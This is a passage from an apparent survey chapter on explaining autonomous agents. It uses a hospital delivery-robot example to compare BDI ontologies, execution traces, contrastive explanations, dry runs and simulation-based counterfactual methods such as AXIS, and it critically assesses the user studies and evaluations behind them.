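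In a BDI version of the delivery robot, the ontology would link the intention to take route B to the belief and the desire behind it. An explainer could then answer "Why does the robot intend to take B?" by following the links back from the intention. The ontology also has classes for the processes that produce, change or remove a belief, desire or intention, and it records when each of these mental states was valid. The explainer could therefore report that the robot formed its belief at ten o'clock from Monday's forecast.

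The ontology includes a class called "justification", a word used in a different sense earlier in this section. Zuppiroli and colleagues use it for a description of the reason or evidence behind a belief, desire or intention. A person or program has to write this description, rather than a reasoner deriving it from the axioms, so the belief may not follow from it.

The third axiom causes a problem for explanation because, taken literally, it requires every belief to motivate some desire. Suppose the robot believes that the corridor walls are white, and its memory contains no desire motivated by that belief. The reasoner treats missing statements as unknown, so it doesn't report an error but infers that an unrecorded desire exists. Similarly, the axioms imply that the low-battery robot's belief about people on route A motivated some desire and supported some intention, although that belief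 played no part in its choice. An explainer for a BDI agent should therefore report only the links that the agent recorded, not those that follow only from the general axioms.

Zuppiroli and colleagues say that the ontology defines what an agent's mental architecture is but does not make the agent run. They connect it to SEMAS, which defines how the agent operates through rules of the form "when this belief arises and these conditions hold, do the following". This is close to the distinction between ontological and mechanistic explanation, although they are describing two parts of a design. In their case study, SEMAS takes statements about Italian researchers and their co-authors from a database of about 100,000 statements and converts them into the agents' beliefs. The statements use the ontology's vocabulary, and they affect what the agents do because the resulting beliefs trigger rules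 that look for advantageous affiliations. The results go back into the database.

They also tested whether the ontology helps a language model reason about an agent's beliefs and intentions. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nine tests of whether it could detect contradictions, with and without the ontology in its prompt. In two of the nine, the model found an inconsistency only when it had the ontology. One of these gains is questionable, because the model classed buying water filters while at work as a contradiction, and many people order things from their desks.

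In another test, the model had to describe an agent that receives a request for a $250 payment and decides to pay. It produced a plausible chain from the request to a belief, a desire and an intention. But the printed result also has the intention triggering the process that generated it, so the intention helps to cause itself. The model used the ontology's terms correctly enough to look convincing, but an explainer that followed the links back would go in a circle. Zuppiroli and colleagues present the tests only as evidence of feasibility, and note that the tests did not fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of the longer prompt.

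### Agents that explain themselves to each other

The delivery robot may also have to explain itself to other machines. Suppose a cleaning robot is about to mop the service corridor and asks why the delivery robot is coming that way. An English sentence would be of limited use, but if both robots use the same ontology, the delivery robot can send its justification, which consists of the general axioms and the facts that A passes through the main corridor and that there are visitors in it. The cleaning robot can then check that the conclusion follows. The delivery robot doesn't need to know anything about mopping, because the cleaning robot can combine the message with its own axioms, such as one that forbids mopping on a busy route, and conclude that it should leave the main corridor until later.

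A common message format is not enough for this. Zuppiroli and colleagues recount that manufacturers of industrial agents often built systems that could communicate only with their own products, and that an international consortium, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, developed standards to connect them. A standard format lets the cleaning robot receive a message containing the term "BusyRoute", but the robot needs the axioms to do anything with that term.

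The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology lets agents share goals by classifying a goal as a description of a state of affairs rather than as a kind of desire, which would belong to one agent. Two delivery robots can then refer to the same goal, "the medicine is on the ward", while each has its own desires and plan. If one breaks down, it can explain what it was trying to achieve in terms the other can adopt unchanged.

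A shared ontology ensures that agents mean the same thing by the terms they share, but not that what they tell each other is true. If the delivery robot's forecast is out of date, the cleaning robot will draw the same false conclusion from it, and their agreement may make the error look more credible.

In practice, even the shared meaning is hard to achieve. Olivares Alarcos reviewed ontologies for robots and found that different developers had repeatedly defined similar concepts, often inconsistently and without reference to each other. Suppose the cleaning robot's manufacturer requires ten people for a route to count as busy. If the delivery robot sends only its conclusion, "A is a busy route", the cleaning robot will accept it and wrongly put off the mopping. If the delivery robot sends its justification too, the cleaning robot can see that their definitions differ in axiom 3, apply its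 own definition to the six people, and start mopping.

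## Building an agent that explains by how it reached its decision

The delivery robot's justification to the cleaning robot proves that route A is busy, but it doesn't include how the delivery robot chose route B. To report that, an explainer needs an execution trace, and what the trace must contain depends on how the agent makes decisions. BDI agents are convenient here because their programs already consist of beliefs, goals and plans, so a log of what the program did is fairly close to something a nurse could read.

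### One reasoning cycle

A BDI agent repeats a short sequence of steps, called its reasoning cycle, for as long as it runs. In AgentSpeak, each plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body. The trigger is the event the plan responds to, such as a new goal. The context condition is what the agent must believe before it can use the plan. The body lists the plan's steps, which can be actions, changes to beliefs or further goals.

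Suppose the delivery robot has these four plans:

| Plan | Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Goal: medicine on the ward | The medicine is on board | Reach the ward; hand over the medicine |
| Charge first | Goal: reach the ward | The battery is low | Reserve the charging point; drive down B |
| Take A | Goal: reach the ward | A is open | Drive down A |
| Take B | Goal: reach the ward | B is open | Drive down B |

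At ten o'clock the robot is already carrying out Deliver, and the first step has given it the goal of reaching the ward. The next cycle goes as follows.

1. **Perception.** The robot reads its sensors and messages. The battery is 80% charged, both routes are open, and the hospital's forecast for route A is six people. The log needs each new reading.
2. **Belief update.** The robot adds "6 people on A" to its beliefs and removes the previous figure. The log needs every addition and removal, because an explanation given at noon has to use what the robot believed at ten.
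3. **Event.** New beliefs and goals produce events, and the robot selects one of them, the goal of reaching the ward. The log needs the event and where it came from.
4. **Applicable plans.** Three plans have a matching trigger. Charge first drops out because the battery is not low, which leaves Take A and Take B. The log needs the result of every check, including the failures, or the explainer cannot say why the robot rejected an option.
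5. **Choice.** A selection function calculates a cost of 7 for A and 6 for B, and picks Take B. The log needs both costs as well as the winner.
6. **Intention.** The robot puts Take B on top of Deliver, which still has the handover to do. The log needs the plan, with its details filled in, and the intention it belongs to.
7. **Action.** The robot drives down B. The log needs the action and, again, its intention.

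The order varies between languages, and some put perception last. Jason, a widely used system for running AgentSpeak programs, has a default selection function that takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, so it would have sent this robot down route A. The engineer has to replace that default with the cost comparison.

In *The Secret Life of Traces*, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues reduce all this to pairs of a state and a "changer", meaning whatever altered the state. A monitor that only checks whether a robot obeyed its rules can work from the changers alone, but an explainer also needs the states. To explain why someone went to a restaurant, for example, one has to know that they were hungry or that the fridge was empty.

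### Walking back from the action

Here is a short trace of the robot's decision:

| Entry | Stage | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention | Goal "medicine on the ward"; medicine on board: yes; selected Deliver as intention 1 |
| 2 | Event | Intention 1 posted the goal "reach the ward" |
| 3 | Perception | Battery 80%; A and B open; forecast for A: 6 people |
| 4 | Belief update | Added "6 people on A"; removed the previous figure |
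| 5 | Event | Selected "reach the ward" |
| 6 | Applicable plans | Charge first: no. Take A: yes. Take B: yes |
| 7 | Choice | Cost of A: 7. Cost of B: 6. Selected Take B |
| 8 | Intention | Intention 1 is now: drive down B, hand over the medicine |
| 9 | Action | Intention 1: drive down B |

When the nurse asks why the robot drove down B, the explainer starts at entry 9 and works backwards. It looks for the latest entry in which intention 1 adopted a plan containing that action, and finds Take B in entry 7. It collects the conditions the robot checked for that choice (entry 6) and the costs it compared. Then it finds the goal that triggered the plan (entry 2) and the plan that posted that goal (entry 1). An answer assembled from these entries might be: "I was delivering medicine and had to reach the ward. Both routes were open and my battery was not low. B had a cost of 6 and A had a cost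 of 7, so I took B."

If the battery had been low, entry 6 would show that the condition for "Charge first" held, and entry 7 would contain no costs. The walk back would not reach the belief about six people on route A, because no entry would connect that belief to the choice.

### The "why did you do that?" button

This procedure began as a debugging aid. Koen Hindriks in 2012 and Michael Winikoff in 2017 proposed ways for programmers to ask a BDI program why it had done something, with answers taken from a log. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted the idea in *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2019) for people who use a robot they did not program, and built a prototype for Gwendolen, another BDI language.

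They also dropped the 2017 version's assumption that an agent finishes one plan before it starts anything else, because many agents switch between several intentions. Suppose the delivery robot also has to return empty trays to the kitchen, and the plan for that, which belongs to intention 2, includes driving down B as well. If the robot selects the tray plan just after Take B and then drives off with the medicine, an explainer that looks for the latest plan containing "drive down B" will wrongly give returning trays as the reason. Koeman and colleagues therefore gave every intention an identity number, such as "intention 1" in the entries above, and limited the search to entries with the same number.

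In principle, tracing the decision back can continue to the moment someone switched the robot on. The prototype stops at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, and the user can click on part of the answer to go further. In one example, a robot explains why it lifted some rubble, and the user can ask why it believed it was at position (5, 5). Unlike the 2017 version, the prototype does not mention that the earlier steps of the plan had succeeded. Koeman and colleagues assumed that end users would not regard this as part of an explanation.

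The prototype turns program code into English using a dictionary that an engineer writes for each application. One example is a drone that inspects oil rigs and has to choose a path between the legs according to the wind. Its dictionary translates "enactRoute(route2, t2)" as "enact route2 with target t2". The English is not very natural, and the researchers acknowledged that the presentation needed work. The prototype also couldn't answer "why not?" questions, and nobody tested it formally, though the drone's developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to its expert operators.

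### Explaining the plan that ran

The delivery robot's explainer needs the trace because two plans in the program contain "drive down B" and only one of them ran. Without the trace, the explainer could look up "drive down B" in the program and report the trigger and condition of a plan that contains it, but that plan might not be the one that ran.

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) builds explanations from plan instances instead. A plan instance is a copy of a plan with its details filled in, stored with the time at which the agent selected it. The paper's example is a robot that searches a grid for garbage. When the current square has no garbage, the robot follows a plan to move to the next square and check again, so the plan calls itself. The robot may run this plan dozens of times before it reaches a square with garbage and selects a different plan. An explanation for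 picking up the garbage would then cite both "there was garbage" and "there was no garbage", but the stored times make clear that there was none at step 1 and some at step 2.

In the formal model, an explanation is a set of factors, each with the time *t* at which it contributed:

- D:(G, t), a desire: the agent was pursuing goal G.
- B:(C, t), a belief: the agent believed that condition C held.
- V:(P1 < P2, t), a "valuing": the agent preferred plan P2 to plan P1.

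A set of rules determines which factors belong to an action. Each plan that led to the action contributes its goal and its context condition. Each plan that the agent could not use contributes the condition that failed, and each usable plan that it passed over contributes a preference. For "drive down B", the rules give six factors:

1. D:(medicine on the ward, 1)
2. B:(medicine on board, 1)
3. D:(reach the ward, 7)
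4. B:(B is open, 7)
5. B:(battery is not low, 7)
6. V:(Take A < Take B, 7)

One more rule includes in the explanation anything that must be true before the action can happen, except what earlier steps had already brought about. If the nurse later asks why the robot handed over the medicine, the explanation leaves out that the robot was on the ward, because an earlier step, driving down B, had put it there.

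The sixth factor, that the robot preferred B, is the one she most wants, but it's the least informative because she could see that for herself. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately leave open where preferences come from, so an engineer who wants the costs in the explanation has to add them. One way would be to give the plan Take B the context condition "B costs less than A", so that the comparison appears among the beliefs in the explanation. The robot would behave the same way without this condition, but its explanation wouldn't mention cost.

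Some ambiguity remains even with plan instances, because the trace of a whole morning may contain instances of both Take B and Charge first. For Jason programs, Winikoff and colleagues therefore assume that an action's name occurs in no more than one plan instance, and ask programmers to rename actions that violate this assumption. They maintain that their assumptions can add superfluous factors to an explanation but not false ones.

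AgentSpeaX also lets agents ask each other for explanations, using two new message types, AskWhy and TellWhy. The cleaning robot can send an AskWhy message to ask why the delivery robot drove down B at entry 9, and can name an alternative, such as driving down A. The cleaning robot suspends the intention that prompted the question, perhaps mopping the service corridor, and can do other work. The delivery robot replies with a TellWhy message containing the factors, or an empty set if it did not perform that action at that time. An agent can also send TellWhy without being asked, and the receiver just stores it. The receiver's programmer decides what it does with an explanation.

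A separate program explains the agent's decisions. The agent reports its beliefs, goals and actions to this program as it runs, without changing how it reasons. The researchers built a working version, but for their case study they translated the garbage robot's log by hand into the format the explainer reads. When they asked why the robot had picked up the garbage, the output they printed listed eight factors, five of which were goals nested inside one another. They did not test the program on users, who would probably have found "I saw garbage" sufficient.

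### Why this rather than that

The nurse asked why the robot took B rather than A, and most of the six factors are irrelevant to that question. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the "rather than A" part of such a question to filter the explanation. He calls what the agent did the fact and the alternative the foil, and removes any factor that would have been the same for both.

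His method arranges the agent's goals and plans as a tree, with the main goal at the top and actions at the bottom. The explainer finds the lowest point above both the fact and the foil, which is where the agent chose between them. It drops the goals and conditions at or above that point, because the agent would have had them either way. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming that someone who asks about this action was not puzzled by the ones before it. It keeps the conditions on the chosen branch and the options at the point of choice that were unavailable or less preferred.

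In his main example, an agent can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors, including that Ann was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", two factors remain. The agent had its own card and preferred using it to using someone else's.

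For the delivery robot, both routes are options under the goal of reaching the ward. The filter removes both goals and the fact that medicine is on board. It leaves "B is open", "the battery is not low" and the preference for B over A. The battery condition stays because "Charge first" was another option at the same choice point, although the nurse did not ask about charging.

People often leave the foil unsaid. In that case the explainer works out every action the agent could have taken instead, generates an explanation for each, and combines them. This is safe but makes the answer longer.

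Winikoff compared the lengths of contrastive and full explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length even when the full one grew longer. Users could therefore benefit more from a filter when the agent is more complicated.

### Did the shorter explanations help?

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. He randomly assigned them to three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about each of two systems, a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did, followed by the explanation if there was one. In the second scenario, for example, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is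 that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and does not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is just that it does not have a mixer.

After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done the right thing. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and how well they understood the system. After every three scenarios, everyone answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, all three groups saw both explanations for every scenario and said which they preferred.

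Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 responses because the participant failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because the short and long measures of trust disagreed too much, leaving 104. The second exclusion is a little uncomfortable because it selects participants by their answers about trust, one of the main outcomes.

Contrastive explanations did lead to more trust than full ones. The table gives the median scores out of 5.

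| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

The difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042). The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations in another passage, but in both versions they are below the medians for no explanation.

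The effect on understanding was much weaker. Participants who received contrastive explanations thought they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, the one with the mixer (p = 0.041). With six tests, there is about a one in four chance of at least one such result even if the explanations make no difference. The question measured only how well people thought they understood, and Winikoff did not test whether they could predict what the system would do next. Contrastive explanations made participants more confident that the system had acted correctly in the first two scenarios, but there was no significant difference in the other four. The two groups gave similar ratings for quality and level of detail.

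Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in scenarios 1 and 2 and the full explanation in scenarios 3 and 4. They showed no significant preference in the last two scenarios.

However, neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In scenarios 3 and 4, participants who had received a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). Contrastive explanations did not have this effect. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can reduce trust.

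The wording of the scenarios suggests other reasons for these results. In scenario 3, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. This answers "why didn't you flip it by throwing it?", which, as Winikoff points out, may not have occurred to anyone. Scenario 4 has a worse version of the same problem. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it heads for a charging station. The foil was charging the battery. Because the low battery was common to both actions, the filter removed it and left the explanation that the drone was not yet at the charging station. Anyone wondering why the drone had abandoned the rescuer would learn nothing from this. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

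The materials also seem to contain a mistake. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanations say it has a task to guide the rescuer. The contrastive versions omit that line. Some of the drone's lower trust score in the full group may therefore come from the explanation not making sense rather than from its length. The pancake robot's result does not have this problem.

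### Explaining only what surprises people

If an explanation can do harm, a robot also needs a way to decide when not to give one. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students and academics about a robot that cleans a kitchen. In one scenario, the user tells the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The cups are on the table next to it, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door with its hands full. The odds that a participant wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high for each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale.

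Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, again out of 5. The highest-rated kind, averaging 4.38, gave the key facts about the situation that had led to the action. Adding an unnecessary action reduced the rating to 4.06, and listing many of the robot's beliefs reduced it to 3.88. Explanations that gave only the overall goal scored about 1.6 and those that gave only a specific action about 1.5, so by these ratings "I am delivering medicine" would be nearly useless to the nurse.

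Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms and implemented them in Jason. The first stores, for each action, the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not among them, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. The delivery robot would explain route B the first time and then stop. This is sensible while its reason for taking B stays the same, but the list contains only pairs of actions, so the robot would not explain taking B later because of a low battery.

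The second algorithm chooses the content of the explanation. It collects the context conditions of the plans above the current one, then looks ahead to the next action that will change one of them. In the kitchen, this is meant to produce an explanation such as "the dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it". Taken literally, though, the published definition leaves out the current plan's own condition. The delivery robot would report that the medicine is on board but not that B is open. An engineer who uses the algorithm should include the current plan's condition too.

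### Explaining what the robot won't do

Working back through a trace requires an action to start from. If a nurse asks the robot "why won't you go through the operating theatre?", the trace may contain no such action, because the robot has never considered going that way.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes answering questions with a dry run, in which the agent reasons about an instruction without carrying it out. The example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store and has to keep a minimum distance from the drums. An inspector who wants to check that it will do so asks why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The explainer passes "go to waypoint X" to the BDI agent as if it were a real instruction. The agent looks for a plan, finds that it cannot carry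 out the relevant one, and reports what stopped it. The explainer uses this report to answer that, according to the robot's map, X is closer to a drum than the robot may go.

For this to work, the explainer must be able to start the agent's reasoning cycle and find the plan that matches the question, which ordinary BDI agents do not allow. It must also stop the cycle before the last step. Otherwise, if the safety rule were missing, the inspector would learn this only when the robot drove up to the drum.

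Answering "why won't you?" requires a longer dry run than answering "why can't you?" To explain why the robot can't go through the operating theatre, the run can stop at the context conditions, because no applicable plan goes that way. If the nurse asks why the robot won't take route A, that check succeeds because A is open, so the run has to continue to the choice, where A loses by 7 to 6. An explainer that stopped at the context conditions could only reply that nothing prevents the robot from taking A, which is true but doesn't answer the nurse's question.

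A dry run also covers only the situation the robot currently believes it is in. The inspector learns that the robot would refuse to approach this drum today, with this map. Changing the assumed situation as well would turn the dry run into a counterfactual simulation. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend a model checker for guarantees that cover every situation. A model checker is a program that works through all the decisions an agent's code could lead to, and one already exists for Gwendolen. They had designed the architecture but not built it.

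### Where the trace stops

Traces get long quickly. The log that Ancona and colleagues print for one reasoning cycle of a simplified garbage robot is 20 lines long, even with its list of plans cut short. All 20 lines have the same timestamp, to the second, so only their order shows what happened first. One way to store less is to record only the changes to an agent's beliefs and goals, from which a program can reconstruct the full state at any step. According to Koeman and colleagues, this avoids most of the slowdown that comes from saving everything. But the log is no easier to read, so an explainer still has to select from it or turn it into accounts at several levels of detail.

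An engineer has to plan the logging before anyone asks a question, because an explainer can't recover a condition that the robot checked but didn't record. Ancona and colleagues made this fairly easy in Jason by extending two of its standard components, so programmers only have to select the extended versions. But the logger can't record what happens outside the agent. If the delivery robot's wheels have their own emergency brake, the robot may stop without any entry in the trace. Luckcuck and colleagues would prevent such gaps by sending a copy of all the system's information to the part that contains the agent and the explainer.

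AgentSpeaX also doesn't record some of the agent's reasoning. It can trace a simple rule, such as one that classes a room as dirty if it contains debris, but not a recursive rule, which applies to its own results. The rule about who governs the parts of an organisation is recursive, so the explainer could report that the robot believed a certain manager was responsible for a ward, but not how it had worked this out.

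Tracing a decision back also stops at the sensors. If the user asks the Gwendolen prototype why the agent formed a belief that came from a sensor, the prototype answers only that the agent perceived it. The trace can show that the robot received a forecast of six people, but not that the forecast was out of date or how the hospital's server arrived at six. An explainer can sometimes pass on the evidence instead. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that when the robot in the waste store avoids an obstacle, it should show the operator the picture, so that the operator can see whether anything was there.

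A learned component raises the same difficulty, and how much it matters depends on where the component is. Luckcuck and colleagues would restrict machine learning to narrow tasks such as recognizing objects in images, so that the trace still covers every decision. Ancona and colleagues describe an agent that uses a neural network to decide how to move through an office. The network gives each neighbouring room a score that estimates the total future reward of going there. Ordinary rules exclude rooms that the agent can't reach directly, and an explainer can report those exclusions like any other failed condition. For the remaining rooms, the log can store each score and whether the agent picked the highest or, while still learning, picked at random.

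An explainer can then say that the agent chose one room over another because it had a higher score. This explanation is faithful, and it resembles the delivery robot's comparison of 6 with 7. But the robot's formula also shows how route A's 7 was calculated from 4 minutes and 6 people. The network's score doesn't break down in this way, so the trace records the score without explaining it.

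## Explaining an agent by observing and simulating its behaviour

A neural network's score at least appears in the trace, but many agents give outsiders no trace. A hospital that leases a delivery robot may have no access to its program, and passengers cannot read a driverless car's planner. People can still watch what such an agent does, and if they can also rerun it under different conditions, they can find out what its behaviour depends on.

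### Changing one thing and running it again

To intervene is to set one feature of a situation to a chosen value, keep everything else the same and let the agent act. Suppose an engineer can run the delivery robot in a simulator but cannot see its cost formula. She runs it ten times, increasing the number of people on route A from 0 to 9. The robot takes route A when there are 0 to 3 people on it and route B when there are 4 or more.

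The hidden formula produces this pattern because the robot chooses route A only if 4 + 0.5 × people is less than 6, which requires fewer than 4 people. With exactly 4, the formula gives 6 for both routes, and this robot chooses B when there is a tie.

If the ten possible numbers of people on A are equally likely, the robot takes B in 6 cases out of 10. If the engineer fixes the number at 6, the robot always takes B, and if she fixes it at 0, the robot never does. So the number of people affects the robot's choice, and she can tell the nurse, "There were six people on A. If it had been empty, the robot would have taken it."

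The size of the difference depends on the cases she tries. If she tried only weekday mornings, when A always has at least 4 people on it, the robot would take B every time and the number of people on A would seem irrelevant. The difference also depends on the other features. If B took 4 minutes instead of 6, the robot would take B even with A empty.

Watching the robot without intervening is less reliable. Suppose its battery tends to be low at noon, when the main corridor is also fullest. A week of observations would show that it takes B at noon, but not whether the crowd or the battery is the cause. The engineer can test the effect of the crowd separately by filling the corridor while the battery is charged.

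Changing one feature at a time can still miss a cause. Suppose the battery is low and there are six people on A. If the engineer reduces the number to two, the robot still takes B, because the plan to charge first sends it that way. If she charges the battery and leaves the six people, it still takes B, because A costs 7. She might conclude that neither feature matters, although the robot would take A if she changed both. An execution trace would have shown her the cause directly, because it would show the robot selecting "Charge first" without calculating any costs.

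Interventions can also test an ontological explanation. If someone says that the robot avoided A because there were visitors on it, the engineer can replace the six visitors with six nurses. The robot with the cost formula still takes B, so the kind of person makes no difference to its choice. A robot that avoids every route its ontology classes as busy would avoid the visitors but not the nurses if its engineer had forgotten the axiom that every nurse is a person. The test would expose the missing axiom.

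However, none of these tests reveals the steps inside the robot. A robot with no cost formula, only the rule "if there are 4 or more people on A, take B", would make the same choices in all ten runs. The engineer could distinguish the two robots by making B take 8 minutes, because with six people on A the first robot would switch to A and the second would still take B. But no test of this kind can distinguish two programs that make the same choice in every situation, such as one that totals both costs and one that stops adding as soon as a route has lost. To tell them apart, she would have to look inside, or intervene on the internal parts as researchers do with neural networks.

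*Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022) describes an older program, Debrief, that used this method to explain simulated agents built on the SOAR architecture. Debrief stored an agent's states during a simulation, then reran the simulation with some of those states changed to look for the causes of the agent's actions. Deciding what to change is hard in a setting like a busy road, which has far too many features to try, though a delivery robot with two routes has only a few.

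### Letting a language model choose the experiments

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that answers questions such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" A language model proposes interventions, and a driving simulator carries them out.

AXIS follows a psychological theory that, among the many causes of an event, people tend to cite one that correlates with the event across similar imagined situations. Suppose a drunk driver hits a tree. In most similar situations, the car crashes if the driver is drunk and does not if the driver is sober. Without the tree, a drunk driver would probably have hit something else. People therefore blame the drinking, although the tree was also necessary for this crash.

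AXIS first describes the scene in text. Raw driving data is long lists of acceleration and steering values, which language models handle badly, so AXIS groups them into named manoeuvres such as "change left" and "stop". The language model then has four commands, which let it add a vehicle, remove one, make one carry out a different manoeuvre from a given moment, or look up what one was doing at a given moment.

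For an intervention, the simulator goes to the relevant moment, overrides the vehicle's normal behaviour and runs the scene from there. It returns what every vehicle did and the rewards for the vehicle in question, which measure factors such as acceleration and collisions. The model writes a provisional explanation and chooses another command. This repeats for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the model decides it has enough information. The model then writes a final explanation from the whole history.

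In the paper's example, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0, which moves to the left. The model uses these commands:

| Command | What the simulator returns | What the model concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Look up vehicle 1 at time 40 | It was changing lanes to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 was responding to vehicle 1 |
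| Keep vehicle 0 in its lane from time 40 | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| Look up vehicle 2 at time 60 | It was yielding | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change blocked its path and slowed it down. The second and third commands support this well, since one shows that vehicle 1 made a difference and the other shows what vehicle 0 gained by moving. The conclusion about vehicle 2 has weaker support, because the model only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing, and a yielding vehicle can influence a lane change by leaving a gap. Removing vehicle 2 would have properly tested whether it had an influence.

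Gyevnár and colleagues call the results "action explanations" and say their method is not immediately suited to interpreting the vehicles' policies mechanistically. The explanation above is causal, but the causes it gives are events on the road.

### How good the explanations were

The researchers tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, and asked up to three questions about each. They used five language models from 2024 and early 2025. As a baseline, each model also explained each scenario from the initial description alone, without the simulator.

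Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, and no people took part. It compared each explanation with one written by the researchers and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also rated how satisfying the explanation was, and used it to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. With no explanation, it predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. The table gives each model's result without AXIS, then with it.

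| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Preference (1–5) | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

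Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction rose for four. Action prediction fell for three, although Gyevnár and colleagues call the results "comparable" in their abstract. The judge predicted both goals and actions slightly worse with DeepSeek-R1's explanations than with no explanation. The researchers suggest that the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, confused the judge by mentioning too many causes.

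These gains are less certain than they look. The percentages are all consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would amount to three questions. The standard errors for correctness are around 0.3, as large as some of the gains. More importantly, the AXIS figures use the best explanation from any round, chosen by the judge's own ratings for preference and correctness, while the baseline had only one attempt. Someone using AXIS on a real question would have no expert answer to help them pick the best round. The researchers report that explanations from intermediate rounds can also beat the baseline, so picking the best round may not account for the whole gain.

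Another weakness is that the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that human listeners might not want. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge this bias and recommend a study with people.

The clearest evidence for AXIS comes from the explanations themselves. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation was that vehicle 0 moved left because vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space". This was plausible but wrong, because vehicle 1 was in the way. With the simulator, GPT-4.1 produced the correct explanation, that vehicle 0 moved to avoid vehicle 1 and keep its speed. The researchers found that AXIS identified the main causes in all five scenarios in which every vehicle drove rationally and was visible.

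It did worse in the other five. In two of them, another vehicle drove irrationally, and the language models mostly ignored this. They seemed to treat everyone as following the rules of the road, so they never tried an intervention in which someone doesn't. The remaining three involved hidden vehicles. In one, a car stops because it sees another car stop on a priority road and infers that something is coming from behind a building. Although the prompts mentioned that there might be hidden vehicles, the models either missed them or treated every other vehicle as hidden. A simulator runs only the queries it receives, so a cause that the language model never queries will not appear in the explanation.

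### When the simulator is wrong

AXIS also assumes that the simulator is a good approximation of both the world and how the agents in it choose their actions. If it isn't, AXIS can get a false answer even to a sensible question.

Suppose the hospital's engineer has an old simulator of the delivery robot in which each person adds 0.2 to the cost instead of 0.5. Even with nine people, A would cost only 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8, so the simulated robot would always take A. She would notice the error quickly, because the real robot took B when there were six people on A. She should therefore check that the simulator reproduces what the real robot did before she changes anything.

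This check does not catch every error. If the simulator's weight is 0.4, A costs 6.4 with six people, and the simulated robot correctly takes B. But with four people, A costs 5.6 in the simulator, so it predicts that the robot would have taken A. For the real robot, A and B would have tied, and it would have taken B. The engineer would give the nurse a false counterfactual from a simulator that had passed its test. She could find the mistake by looking through past deliveries for a morning with exactly four people on A.

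Errors in simulating other agents can be harder to find. The vehicles in AXIS's simulator follow standard planning algorithms, whereas human drivers hesitate, misjudge gaps and get distracted. If simulated drivers always give way, an explainer might report that a car braked unnecessarily for a merging vehicle, when braking prevented a collision with a driver who was not going to yield. The AXIS evaluation took place entirely in simulation, so it does not show how often this would happen on real roads.

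The language model can make such errors more convincing because it turns whatever the simulator returns into fluent sentences, and the listener can't tell from the wording that the prediction was poor.

### Inferring what an agent is trying to do

Sometimes there is no simulator, only recordings of what the agent did. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that uses such recordings to give teleological explanations. The method builds an intention-aware policy graph, which maps the situations the agent gets into and how often it moves from one to another.

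Each node of the graph is a type of situation, or state. Each link records how often the agent took a certain action in that state and where this led. The probability of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′ is

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

The first factor reflects the agent's choices, and the second reflects how the world responds.

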